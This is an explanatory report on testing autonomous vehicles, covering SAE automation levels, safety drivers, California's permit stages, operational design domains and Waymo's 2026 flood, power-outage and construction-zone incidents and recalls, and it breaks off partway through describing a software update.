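# Operational Design Domain Limits and Safety-Driver Interventions in Autonomous Vehicle Testing

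## How autonomous vehicles are tested on public roads

An autonomous vehicle is a car, van or truck with an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that can do all the driving on a stretch of road without human supervision. Developers design an ADS to work within an operational design domain (ODD), a stated set of conditions such as particular roads, speeds, weather and hours of the day. Before a company runs the vehicle without a safety driver, it normally tests it on public roads with one, a trained person at the wheel who monitors the ADS and takes over when it fails or may be about to fail. Each takeover is called an intervention. Under rules that California replaced in April 2026, companies testing there had to report many of their interventions every year as "disengagements".

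### Driver assistance and automated driving

Engineers and regulators take most of their vocabulary from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known as J3016. It is published by SAE International, an association of engineers that writes standards for the vehicle industries. J3016 defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), based on who performs the driving task. That task covers the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, detecting and recognizing what is on the road, responding to it, planning maneuvers such as lane changes, and signaling with lights or horn. It does not include choosing the destination or departure time.

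At Level 1 a feature controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both. The human driver does the rest of the driving task and constantly supervises the feature. From Level 3 upward the system performs the entire driving task while it is on, and only systems at these levels count as automated driving systems (ADS). A Level 3 system may ask a person to take over when it meets a problem, so that person must stay ready to drive. A Level 4 system must handle the problem itself but drives only under limited conditions, while a Level 5 system would drive under all conditions. SAE International's (2021) chart of the levels adds that features at Levels 3 and 4 "will not operate unless all required conditions are met". This describes the intended design, and it is harder to establish whether a real vehicle detects that those conditions are no longer met.

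A member of the committee behind J3016 told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), SAE's magazine, that the committee wanted a "very bright line" between Levels 0 to 2 and Levels 3 to 5, and that there is no such thing as "Level 2-Plus". Which side of the line a system falls on depends on its design, not on how the person in the seat behaves. Someone who stops watching the road while using a Level 1 cruise control is negligent but is still the driver.

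To a pedestrian, a Level 4 prototype with a safety driver looks much the same as a Level 2 car with its owner, because in both, software steers while a person sits at the wheel. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses testing in the state. Its 2026 rules, the *Order to Adopt*, state that an autonomous test vehicle keeps that status even when a person monitors it and stands ready to take over. To decide which level a vehicle belongs to, the DMV may consider demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media coverage.

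CBT News reported that Tesla's ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area uses human drivers with the company's Full Self-Driving software, a driver-assistance product rather than an ADS. But in March 2025, Tesla was also on the DMV's list of companies permitted to test an ADS with a safety driver.

### A lidar failure on a city street

Suppose a Level 4 test car is driving itself down a city street at 25 miles per hour when its lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, stops working. The cameras and radar still work, but the ADS can no longer reliably judge how far away things are. In J3016, this is a system failure, a malfunction that keeps the system from reliably performing its part of the driving task on a sustained basis.

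The fallback is the response, by a person or the system, when an automated driving system (ADS) fails or exits its operational design domain (ODD). An ODD exit occurs when actual conditions no longer meet those the system was built for. Fallback is a separate function from driving, and a system that can do one may be unable to do the other. At SAE International's Level 3, for example, the ADS drives competently but may need a person to respond when it fails.

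When a safety driver takes the wheel, automated driving ends. The driver then either drives the car back to the depot by hand or pulls over. If the driver stops because the trip should not continue, the car has reached a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. If the driver continues by hand, the fallback has succeeded without the car reaching that condition.

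If some sensors fail and there is no safety driver, a Level 4 automated driving system (ADS) has to perform the fallback alone. It might switch on the hazard lights, steer to the curb using its remaining sensors, stop, and call for help. A Level 3 system with the same fault would issue a request to the person in the seat to take over and keep driving, perhaps more slowly, for at least several seconds while that person got ready. If a complete loss of power disabled the ADS itself, the vehicle would, as a last resort, come to a controlled stop along the path it was already following. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and classes it as a function of the vehicle, not of the ADS.

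The word "minimal" in "minimal risk condition" is relative. SAE International accepts a stop within the current travel lane as a minimal risk condition, as well as more elaborate maneuvers that clear the lane or return the vehicle to its base. A car stopped in a live lane at night is stable, but its safety depends on the traffic approaching from behind.

### Who can take over

California calls the safety driver an "autonomous vehicle test driver." California DMV rules require this person to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and the ADS, and be able to take physical control at any time and perform the fallback immediately. The DMV also expects the driver to know the technology's limits and to be able to drive safely in every condition the vehicle may reasonably encounter. Drivers must have held a license for at least three years and have no convictions for drunk or drugged driving in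 the past ten. Companies must train their drivers to recover from hazardous situations and must match the training to the driver's experience and the system's maturity, because early prototypes and mature systems fail in different ways.

A test may also involve a remote driver or a remote assistant. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving task in real time, with control over steering, braking and acceleration. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information, advice or a revised goal while the ADS keeps driving. The interview in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering illustrates the difference with a passing maneuver. If a distant human steers and brakes over a wireless link to make the pass, that is remote driving, and the vehicle counts as Level 3. If the human sends instructions and the car carries out the maneuver itself, that is remote assistance, and the vehicle counts as Level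 4.

The safety driver and the remote driver can take over the driving task, but the remote assistant cannot. However, the DMV requires that an assistant be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there. In the lidar example, an assistant could stop the car or help the ADS choose a place to pull in, but could not drive it home. A remote driver could drive it home if the cameras and the data link were good enough.

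Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, also point out that a remote driver can take over a moving vehicle if the ADS requests help early enough, whereas a remote assistant can help only after the vehicle has stopped itself, which may hold up traffic and create a new problem. They favor remote driving for the harder situations, though Hans works for Vay, a company that sells it. They concede that remote driving places greater demands on the network and note that the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox have chosen remote assistance.

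Remote help can also run short when many vehicles need it at once, whereas a safety driver is already in the car and has only that one to look after. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's vehicles stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes.

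### California's three permits

California's legislature opened public roads to testing in 2012. In 2014, the DMV issued rules for testing with a safety driver. It added rules for driverless testing and deployment in April 2018, and rewrote all of its rules on April 28, 2026. A company now moves through three stages, each with its own permit.

| Stage | Who drives | What the DMV requires first | Companies, June 2026 |
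|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered testing | ADS, with a safety driver at the wheel | Trials under controlled conditions | 36 |
| Driverless testing | ADS, with remote support | 50,000 miles of drivered testing (500,000 for heavy vehicles) | 6 have received a permit |
| Deployment | ADS, in public operation | A further 50,000 miles of driverless testing (500,000 for heavy vehicles) | 3 have received a driverless permit; 1 or 2 still hold a deployment permit |

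Before 2026, the DMV set no minimum mileage for moving from one testing stage to the next, and it did not allow heavy vehicles, those with a weight rating of 10,001 pounds or more, to test at all. Heavy vehicles must now drive ten times the distance required of lighter ones, although a truck developer may complete up to 400,000 of its first 500,000 miles in other states. Vehicles that cannot exceed 25 miles per hour need only 10,000 miles with a safety driver. A company must keep a valid drivered permit for as long as it holds a driverless one.

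Members of the public may ride in a test vehicle, but the company may not charge them. A drivered permit covers any public road in the state, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025). That page listed 30 companies in March 2025, down from a peak of 58, and the number had risen to 36 by June 2026.

The California State Assembly paper is inconsistent about how many companies have reached the later stages. It reports that three companies have received a driverless deployment permit. One of them, Cruise, lost both that permit and its permission to test without a driver after an October 2023 collision in which its car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. That would leave two, but the paper gives the number of current holders as "one or two" and elsewhere calls Waymo the only company with a deployment permit. It also counts one company with a deployment permit for a Level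 3 system, which needs a human operator. These figures suggest that Waymo was deploying driverless vehicles in June 2026, but leave the status of any other company unclear.

The number of permits is a poor guide to how much testing takes place. Test vehicles covered more than 9 million miles in California between December 2024 and November 2025. Nearly half of that distance, 4.192 million miles, was driverless, though only a handful of companies had permits for driverless testing. Safety drivers supervised the rest.

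### Why a test needs a human backup

A Level 4 ADS is supposed to perform its own fallback, but a prototype still needs a person at the wheel because the fallback is one of the functions under test. A company that relied on the fallback to keep the test safe would be assuming that it works before testing had shown that it does.

An ADS also cannot respond to a failure it has not detected. The lidar in the example stopped working, which software can detect easily. If it had kept reporting plausible but wrong distances, the car might have continued at full speed without warning, and the only independent check would have been a person looking through the windshield.

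Companies find many faults before they test on public roads. The California DMV requires them to test first under controlled conditions that simulate each operational design domain (ODD) as closely as practicable, and to reasonably determine that the vehicle is safe to operate in that ODD. Engineers can fix the faults they find on a track or in a simulator before road testing begins, so the faults that remain mostly involve situations nobody thought to test.

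In October 2021, a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, found that the car struck the sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated driving system (ADS) shutting down. The California State Assembly paper attributes the shutdown to tiny rounding discrepancies in the software's arithmetic. A diagnostic check could misread one of these as an error in the car's location, and the system turned itself off over a difference that did not matter. A test plan is unlikely to cover such a fault. Pony.ai corrected the code after the crash, and when the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reinstated the company's permit by late 2022, it required a safety driver.

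A person at the wheel would have had 2.5 seconds to notice the shutdown, take hold and steer, and a car traveling at 25 miles per hour covers about 28 meters in that time. A human backup lowers the risk of testing only to the extent that the human can act soon enough.

A company needs safety drivers again whenever it wants to expand where or how its driverless vehicles operate. Under the 2026 rules, a company seeking to change the operating parameters of an existing driverless permit must first show at least 25,000 miles driven with a safety driver, or 250,000 for heavy vehicles. A system that has performed well on some streets may have faults that appear only on others.

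This leaves two questions. The first is what a vehicle does at the edge of its stated conditions, when it meets a closed lane, an overhanging truck or anything else its designers did not provide for, and whether it recognizes that it has met such a situation. The second is what a count of safety-driver interventions shows about the safety of the system, since once a driver takes over, nobody can observe whether the ADS would have crashed, stopped safely or driven on without trouble.

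## What an operational design domain is and how a vehicle leaves it

An ODD begins as a written description and limits where a vehicle drives only once engineers turn it into software, maps or instructions to staff. J3016 defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which an automated driving system is designed to function. These include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. The French transport ministry's infrastructure directorate, DGITM (2022), traces the J3016 wording to a definition that the US Department of Transportation used in 2016, which named road types, speed range and weather. Both definitions contain the phrase "including but not limited to", so a developer can follow either and still omit a condition that later proves important.

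An ODD describes the conditions engineers designed the system for, not those in which it has proved safe. ASAM, a standards body for automotive testing and simulation, argues in its concept paper on a common ODD format that a developer has to define the ODD before anyone can establish what the system can and cannot do.

### Sorting the conditions

BSI PAS 1883, a British specification from 2020, and ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, sort operating conditions into three groups. Scenery covers fixed features such as road types, lanes and junctions. Environmental conditions include weather and light. Dynamic elements are other traffic and the automated vehicle.

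The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, divides the same conditions into finer categories in its best practice for describing an ODD. Its lexicon has seven headings: weather, road surface, roadway infrastructure, operational constraints, road users, non-static roadside objects, and connectivity. Connectivity is included because a driverless vehicle may need a data link to get help. A developer following the best practice starts with the road network, describes the fixed infrastructure, adds the constraints, and then writes a narrative description of the ODD.

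The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* adds two items that are easy to forget: how recent the map data are, and how often the vehicle encounters rare but permitted situations, such as toll booths and police traffic stops.

Small changes in how terms are defined can change what a vehicle may do. Suppose an ODD permits "all urban roads", and a later version of the language used to write ODDs counts alleys as urban roads. The same ODD would then allow the vehicle into alleys, where nobody has tested it. *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021), from the British transport innovation center Connected Places Catapult, therefore proposes tying every ODD description to one version of the language and showing users any change in meaning when they move the description to another version.

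### One short ODD and one wet evening

Suppose a company wrote the ODD below for a robotaxi, and the car set out at 8:40 on a rainy evening. All the figures are invented.

| Attribute | Permitted values | 8:40 pm | 8:47 pm | 8:52 pm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Mapped streets of one district | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Road's speed limit | 35 mph or less | 30 mph | 30 mph | 30 mph |
| Time of day | 6 am to 10 pm | Inside | Inside | Inside |
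| Rain | Up to 0.3 inches an hour | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Visibility | At least 500 feet | 900 feet | 700 feet | 600 feet |
| Traffic signals | Working or dark | Working | Working | Working |
| Car's own speed | Up to 35 mph, but only 25 mph when rain exceeds 0.1 inches an hour | 30 mph | 30 mph | 20 mph |

At 8:40 the car is within its ODD. At 8:47 the rain is below the rain limit and the car's speed of 30 mph is below the general speed limit, but 30 mph is too fast for that much rain, so the car has left the ODD. It can return by slowing to 25 mph. At 8:52 the rain is too heavy for driving at any speed, so the trip has to end.

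In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) call the list of attributes and their ranges the taxonomy, and the rules that link attributes the ontology. The rule about speed in rain is part of the ontology. Ranges are often easy to write down, but the links between attributes are much harder, and Christensen and colleagues consider some almost impossible to define in advance, for instance where they depend on weather.

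### More combinations than anyone can drive

In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) tried to list what a developer has to validate, covering the ODD, the objects and events a vehicle must detect and respond to, its maneuvers, and its handling of faults. The objects include funeral processions, street dining, farm animals, spilled cargo and low-flying aircraft. The events include a civilian directing traffic, an attempted carjacking and a chair left out to reserve a parking space. Koopman and Fratrik warn that no such list is likely to be complete. Koopman also argues that drawing a boundary on a map falls far short of making validation manageable, since even a small district can have parades, spilled cargo and children in the road.

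The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of attributes. If testers pick three values for each of the seven attributes in the table, they get 3⁷, or 2,187, combinations. With twenty attributes they get 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion. Driving just one mile in each of these, which would provide very little evidence, would take California's test vehicles about 387 years at their combined 9 million miles a year.

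Testers therefore sample the possible combinations of conditions, often by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. Twenty attributes form 190 pairs. If each attribute has three values, there are 1,710 pairs of values to cover, and any one drive covers 190 of them. A few dozen well-chosen drives can cover them all. This method works well for faults that need two conditions at once, but it can miss a fault that appears only when rain, darkness and a faded lane marking occur together.

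### Outside, inside and unwritten

Three more moments from the same evening show why "it left its ODD" is often a poor description of what went wrong.

At 8:43 the car misclassifies a plastic bag as a child and brakes hard. The drive meets every condition in the table, so the failure is inside the ODD, and the engineers have to improve the driving software.

At 8:45 the car reaches a street flooded by a burst water main. The rain is light, visibility is good and the street is on the map. The ODD does not list standing water, so a check against the table would let the car continue.

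At 8:52 the rain exceeds the limit set in the car's operational design domain (ODD), so the car has left its ODD. It now has to detect the rain and perform its fallback, and better driving in dry weather would not help it do either.

The burst main is the hardest case to classify because the answer depends on how the ODD treats conditions it doesn't mention. If they are allowed by default, the flooded street is inside the ODD, and the developer is responsible to the public for providing a car that can handle it. If they are excluded by default, the street is outside the ODD, and the car should have stopped. A developer can settle this by stating which default applies, but the car still needs a way to recognize the water.

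Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, point out that descriptions of an operational design domain depend on people's understanding of how conditions vary and what limitations to expect. The descriptions leave out any conditions that this understanding missed. Adding more attributes reduces the number of missing conditions but does not show how many remain.

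### Floodwater in San Antonio and Atlanta

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Its automated driving system (ADS) detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but still drove in. The flood swept it into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Nobody was hurt. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reported two flash flood warnings in the area that day and 4.42 inches of rain at the airport.

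Waymo restricted its operations the same day, and its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that a vehicle "may slow but not stop" on higher-speed roads when it detects a flooded lane it might be unable to cross. The recall covered 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation Waymo automated driving systems, all in vehicles capable of driverless operation.

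Waymo, which owns the whole fleet, used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow the systems' "approved scope of operation", excluding more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. No car had to visit a workshop for the change. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) treated it as an interim remedy. In its May 11 letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the agency required an amended report describing the final remedy.

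The recall report does not include the ODD that applied that morning, so it is unclear whether the car was outside its ODD when it drove into the floodwater. If the ODD excluded flooded lanes, the car left it, the ADS detected the relevant condition, and the fallback failed. If the ODD allowed heavy rain and whatever water came with it, the failure happened inside the ODD. In both cases, the ADS could detect floodwater, so the engineers had not overlooked it, and the fault lay in what the car did after detecting it.

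A month later, with the new restrictions in place, floodwater from a storm trapped an empty Waymo car in Atlanta on May 20. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, the company said this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood watch, advisory or warning, and before Waymo's internal triggers took effect. Waymo said that only this car needed recovery and that the storm had "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others.

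One of the others was carrying Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the local newspaper, whose 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that the car got stuck three times. It first pulled over for safety into a flooded church parking lot. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Finally, it took the right lane under a bridge, although the water was shallower on the left and cars were getting through more easily there. Knudsen said that a customer service agent reversed the car out of the water twice. A passenger could not easily tell whether the agent was driving remotely or had sent an instruction that the ADS carried out.

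Her ride also shows how narrow the recall was, because the recall concerned higher-speed roads, not church parking lots. Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback, but here it took the car into the hazard it needed to avoid. Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how a vehicle would respond to a flood with another cause, such as a burst water main. That gap is important because a weather alert would not warn of a burst water main.

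Waymo had more notice of the storm that hit San Francisco on November 18, 2026. The company tracked its approach for hours and reduced its fleet before suspending service shortly after 11 am, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Even so, at least five Waymo cars stopped in flooded streets, Mayor Daniel Lurie said. For the next storm, Waymo suspended service at 4 am on Monday, November 23, after several days of talks with the city, as the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported. Suspending service before a storm is the most reliable restriction because parked cars cannot drive into floodwater, but it leaves passengers without the service.

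### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut across about a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo had planned for dark signals and designs its cars to treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

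Sometimes, however, a car at a dark signal requested confirmation from a remote assistant before going through. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, so cars waited, and some held up traffic on already full streets. Waymo had its fleet pull over and park, then brought the cars back to its depots in waves.

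Waymo said in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The company said at a city hearing in March 2026 that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for its entire fleet. If all of them had been free to help San Francisco, each would have had about 12 cars.

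Sources differ on how far the mobile network was to blame. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reported that 5G service failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Most then pulled over, it said, but 63 reportedly stopped in intersections to await instructions. Waymo's own account concerns the backlog of requests and does not mention a lost connection. Both could be true of different cars. The question is harder to settle because Waymo's lawyer told an administrative law judge in January that the number of cars stalled by confirmation delays was a trade secret (SFist, *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing*, 2026).

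Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a network and that regulators had created the problem by requiring a 5G connection. The California State Assembly describes the 2018 rules as requiring a communication link between the vehicle and a remote operator. That requirement does not explain why a car would wait in an intersection when the link fails, especially if most of the other cars pulled over.

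Waymo's own account of the design places a single dark traffic signal inside the ODD. But hundreds of cars requested remote assistance at once, and most ODD attributes describe the surroundings of one vehicle, which don't include the length of the queue for a remote assistant. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

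That account of the queue is persuasive, but it gives too little weight to the cars' own behavior, because each ADS still had to choose where to wait, whatever caused the delay. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith makes an argument he has made for years, that J3016 should set a floor for what counts as a minimal risk condition. In his view, a system that keeps moving safely or reaches such a condition while awaiting help belongs at Level 4, while one that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, is arguably only Level 3. By that standard, a car stuck in an intersection had failed at its fallback, even if the dark signal was within its ODD and no one would count the queue as a driving condition.

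Smith also noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, staff may have to move particular cars first, which is hard if the company's systems treat each car separately. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional outages so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively. This should shorten the queue in the next power cut, but it would help less in an earthquake, where roads as well as signals may fail. Koopman told Cyprus Mail (*Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026) that regulators should now require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake.

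### How a system can detect an ODD exit

The simplest safeguard is to restrict the car's possible routes before it moves. If a company leaves freeways out of the map that its route planner uses, the planner cannot send the car onto one. The same method can close a low-lying road when rain is forecast. It fails when the street no longer matches the map, or when a hazard appears somewhere nobody had marked as risky.

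Weather controls apply to a whole area. Waymo told AccuWeather that it monitors forecasts, alerts and live conditions and adjusts its service accordingly. In Atlanta, the flooding began before the alerts arrived. Forecasts also cover too wide an area to predict the depth of water under a particular bridge, which depends on its drains. Debris had clogged many of Atlanta's drains that day.

The car's own sensors can measure conditions on the street. They can also show that the ADS is detecting its surroundings less well, for example when spray shortens the lidar's range. But this check can miss a sensor that fails without signaling a fault. Water is a particular problem because cameras and lidar mostly detect its surface, and a flood that looks shallow may cover a washed-out road.

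A runtime monitor is software that compares measured conditions with the ODD while the car is driving. For the robotaxi in the table, it would have raised an alarm at 8:47, when 30 mph became too fast for the rain. It would not have raised one for the burst main two minutes earlier, because the table has no row for standing water.

Out-of-distribution detection tries to catch conditions nobody wrote down, by asking whether the present situation resembles those the system has already met. Christensen and colleagues offer a version that needs no expert-written list of limits. They take recorded conditions that belong to the ODD and treat each record as an anchor point. A new condition x gets a score from each anchor, equal to 1 at the anchor itself and falling toward 0 with distance. The method combines the scores like this:

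α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))

The condition counts as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. For example, if two anchors have scores of 0.61 and 0.14, the combined score is 1 − 0.39 × 0.86, or about 0.66, which passes a threshold of 0.5. A condition much farther away, with scores of 0.01 and almost 0, falls below the threshold.

Engineers set the threshold using records that they know belong to the ODD but did not use in the construction. They decide in advance what share of these records the method may wrongly exclude. If they also have examples known to lie outside the ODD, the method reduces the influence of nearby anchors until every such example falls below the threshold. This guarantee covers only the examples they supply. Christensen and colleagues validated the method on synthetic data and an aviation case, so its performance on city streets has yet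 to be shown.

The method also measures distance only along recorded attributes. If nobody records water depth, a flooded street and a dry one can occupy the same point. A neural network using camera images directly might detect the difference, but Christensen and colleagues leave out learned detectors because such a detector would need training, assurance and an ODD of its own. Unusual appearance is also an imperfect guide to danger, since a strange-looking street festival may be easy to pass at walking speed and an ordinary-looking puddle can hide a deep hole.

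Once a detector raises an alarm, the ADS may be able to return to its ODD by slowing down or choosing another route. Otherwise it has to perform the fallback, with or without remote help. In San Antonio the car detected the hazard but responded too weakly. In San Francisco the cars were so cautious that they sent more requests than people could answer. A more sensitive detector would not have fixed either problem, and in San Francisco it would probably have made the queue of requests longer.

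### Moving the boundary after a failure

Developers write their own ODDs and can rewrite them. A company could therefore remove the conditions of each crash from its ODD and continue to claim that its ADS is safe within that ODD, however many crashes occurred. The public would learn very little from this claim, because the ODD would include only conditions in which the ADS had not yet crashed.

After one of its cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Waymo appears to have excluded more of the conditions in which that could happen from its ODD by the end of the day. The same road in the same rain could therefore be inside the ODD in the morning and outside it in the evening, with no improvement in how the car handled floods.

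Even so, narrowing the ODD can be a sound safety measure. It reduces exposure to a known hazard immediately, while a software fix may take months, and continuing to drive into floods in the meantime would be hard to defend. California's 2026 rules also allow the DMV to restrict a company's ODD. The objection is strongest when a company removes a condition from its ODD and also erases the failure from its record.

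That did not happen here, because the recall report defines the defective product as the ADS "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026", which ties the failure to the version that produced it. NHTSA also refused to treat the narrower scope as a full resolution. Connected Places Catapult recommends keeping versions of ODD language distinct and changes of meaning visible. If ODDs themselves had dated versions, an outsider could judge each failure against the limits that applied when it happened, and could count how often a developer had to narrow them.

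Narrowing an operational design domain protects people only if the system can detect the new boundary in time and has somewhere safe to go when it does. A company can quickly exclude floodwater on paper, but the water in Atlanta arrived before any trigger took effect, so the new boundary did not protect those cars. By that test, the November 23 suspension was a strong restriction and the April restrictions were weak ones.

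Freeways are easier to exclude because their locations are fixed and mapped. A later Waymo recall covered cars that could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, the interim remedy was again to narrow the scope of operation, this time by restricting freeway driving. Excluding only the construction zones would have been much harder, since a crew can close a lane overnight and the map may still show it as open.

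## Construction zones and closed lanes

Between April and November 2026, Waymo reported 24 cases of its cars entering closed lanes or construction zones on freeways. Eleven occurred after a recall and a software update that should have prevented them.

### Why a work zone is hard to drive through

Suppose a robotaxi is traveling at 65 mph at night in the middle lane of a three-lane freeway, and a crew has closed the right lane for repairs. The car's stored map still shows three open lanes. The map normally helps the ADS follow lanes in rain or glare, but here the ADS has to give its sensors priority over the map. The company can mark planned closures before the cars set out, but those markings will also be wrong if the crew starts early, finishes late or moves its cones a few hundred yards.

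In a construction zone, the old lane markings still run straight into the closed lane, while a line of cones cuts across them at an angle. A human driver treats the cones as a continuous barrier. Software that searches for free space detects small, separate objects with gaps wide enough for a car, so the ADS has to infer a barrier that doesn't physically exist. It can't treat every cone as part of a barrier, because a stray cone in an open lane doesn't close that lane.

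Temporary signs may be the car's only source of some information, such as a ramp closure. The car passes each sign once, at speed, and a truck in the next lane may hide the sign.

At higher speeds, the ADS also has to recognize all this from farther away. A car braking gently, at 3 meters per second squared, needs about 140 meters to stop from 65 mph but only 30 meters from 30 mph. A cone 140 meters away at night is a small target for a camera or lidar.

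Workers and police officers also direct traffic by hand, and their instructions still apply when the car can no longer see them. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that on May 8, 2026, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection when an officer signaled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies is a car-enthusiast site, but a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, also describes a car that followed an officer's directions before something blocked its view. The car needed to keep following the instruction until someone withdrew it. Better recognition of hand signals would not have prevented the crash, because the car had already recognized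 the signal.

Even when the ADS detects a possible lane closure, its planner, the software that chooses the car's path, has to compare the risk of entering that lane with other risks. A simple planner might multiply the probability of a bad outcome by its severity and choose the path with the lowest result. Suppose the car ahead brakes suddenly. Staying behind it gives a result of 20, and the lane to the right is empty but may be closed. The table uses made-up numbers to show which path the planner would choose.

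| What the ADS detects | Probability it gives to a closure | Cost set for entering a closed lane | Expected cost of moving right | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real closure, poorly recognized | 10% | 100 | 10 | Enters the closed lane |
| Real closure, well recognized | 90% | 100 | 90 | Stays |
| Real closure, poorly recognized | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | Stays |
| Real closure, almost missed | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | Enters the closed lane |
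| Open lane with one stray cone | 3% | 1,000 | 30 | Stays, though moving was safe |

Engineers can keep the car out of the closed lane by improving its recognition of closures or by increasing the planner's penalty for entering. A higher penalty does little when the ADS has almost entirely missed the closure. It also keeps the car from taking a safe escape route because of a stray cone, which may itself be dangerous.

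### Phoenix and the Bay Area in the spring

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at Waymo, said that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds and that construction and police activity can differ from those on city streets. Waymo therefore knew about the hazard before the launch.

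Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) begins with events in Phoenix. One car on April 11 and five on April 19 failed to recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on April 20. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had made operational changes, including better awareness of freeway closures.

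On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones that marked the closure. The next day, Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it had found and addressed the root causes. The filing records an earlier freeway pause in April, but not its extent, although news reports usually count the May pause as the first of the year.

Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone that month. He told CBS News that the car sped up with construction signs, lights and police in the distance (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). It eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighborhood. A safety driver could have braked as soon as the car reached the cones. Slade later wrote that he had felt "utterly helpless", in a post reproduced in SFist's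 *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on June 1, and on June 8 it decided on a recall, 58 days after the first Phoenix event. Recall 26E035 covered 3,871 fifth-generation systems, all capable of driverless freeway operation. Waymo said the ADS either gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

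Waymo attributes the Phoenix entries to its cars' failure to recognize the closures. For the Bay Area entries it lists both causes, joined by "and/or", so the filing doesn't show how many of the seven cars recognized the closure and entered anyway. Slade's account suggests a recognition failure, since a car that had detected road workers around it should have slowed down, though a passenger can't tell what the planner was trying to avoid.

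Five of the Phoenix entries happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a layout that misleads one is likely to mislead others, and the fleet can repeat the mistake until someone at the company notices.

### The June update

Waymo started installing new software on June 16, began to resume freeway operations on June 25, and had updated every vehicle capable of driverless operation by June 29. Public rides did not resume until the end of July, starting in Phoenix. The filing does not specify who, if anyone, rode in the cars on freeways in between.

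When Waymo first filed the recall on June 17, it promised software that would help cars avoid construction zones and detect when they were inside one. Its amended filing of July 2 describes the finished remedy:

- The ADS recognizes freeway construction zones better and gives them more appropriate priority over other hazards.
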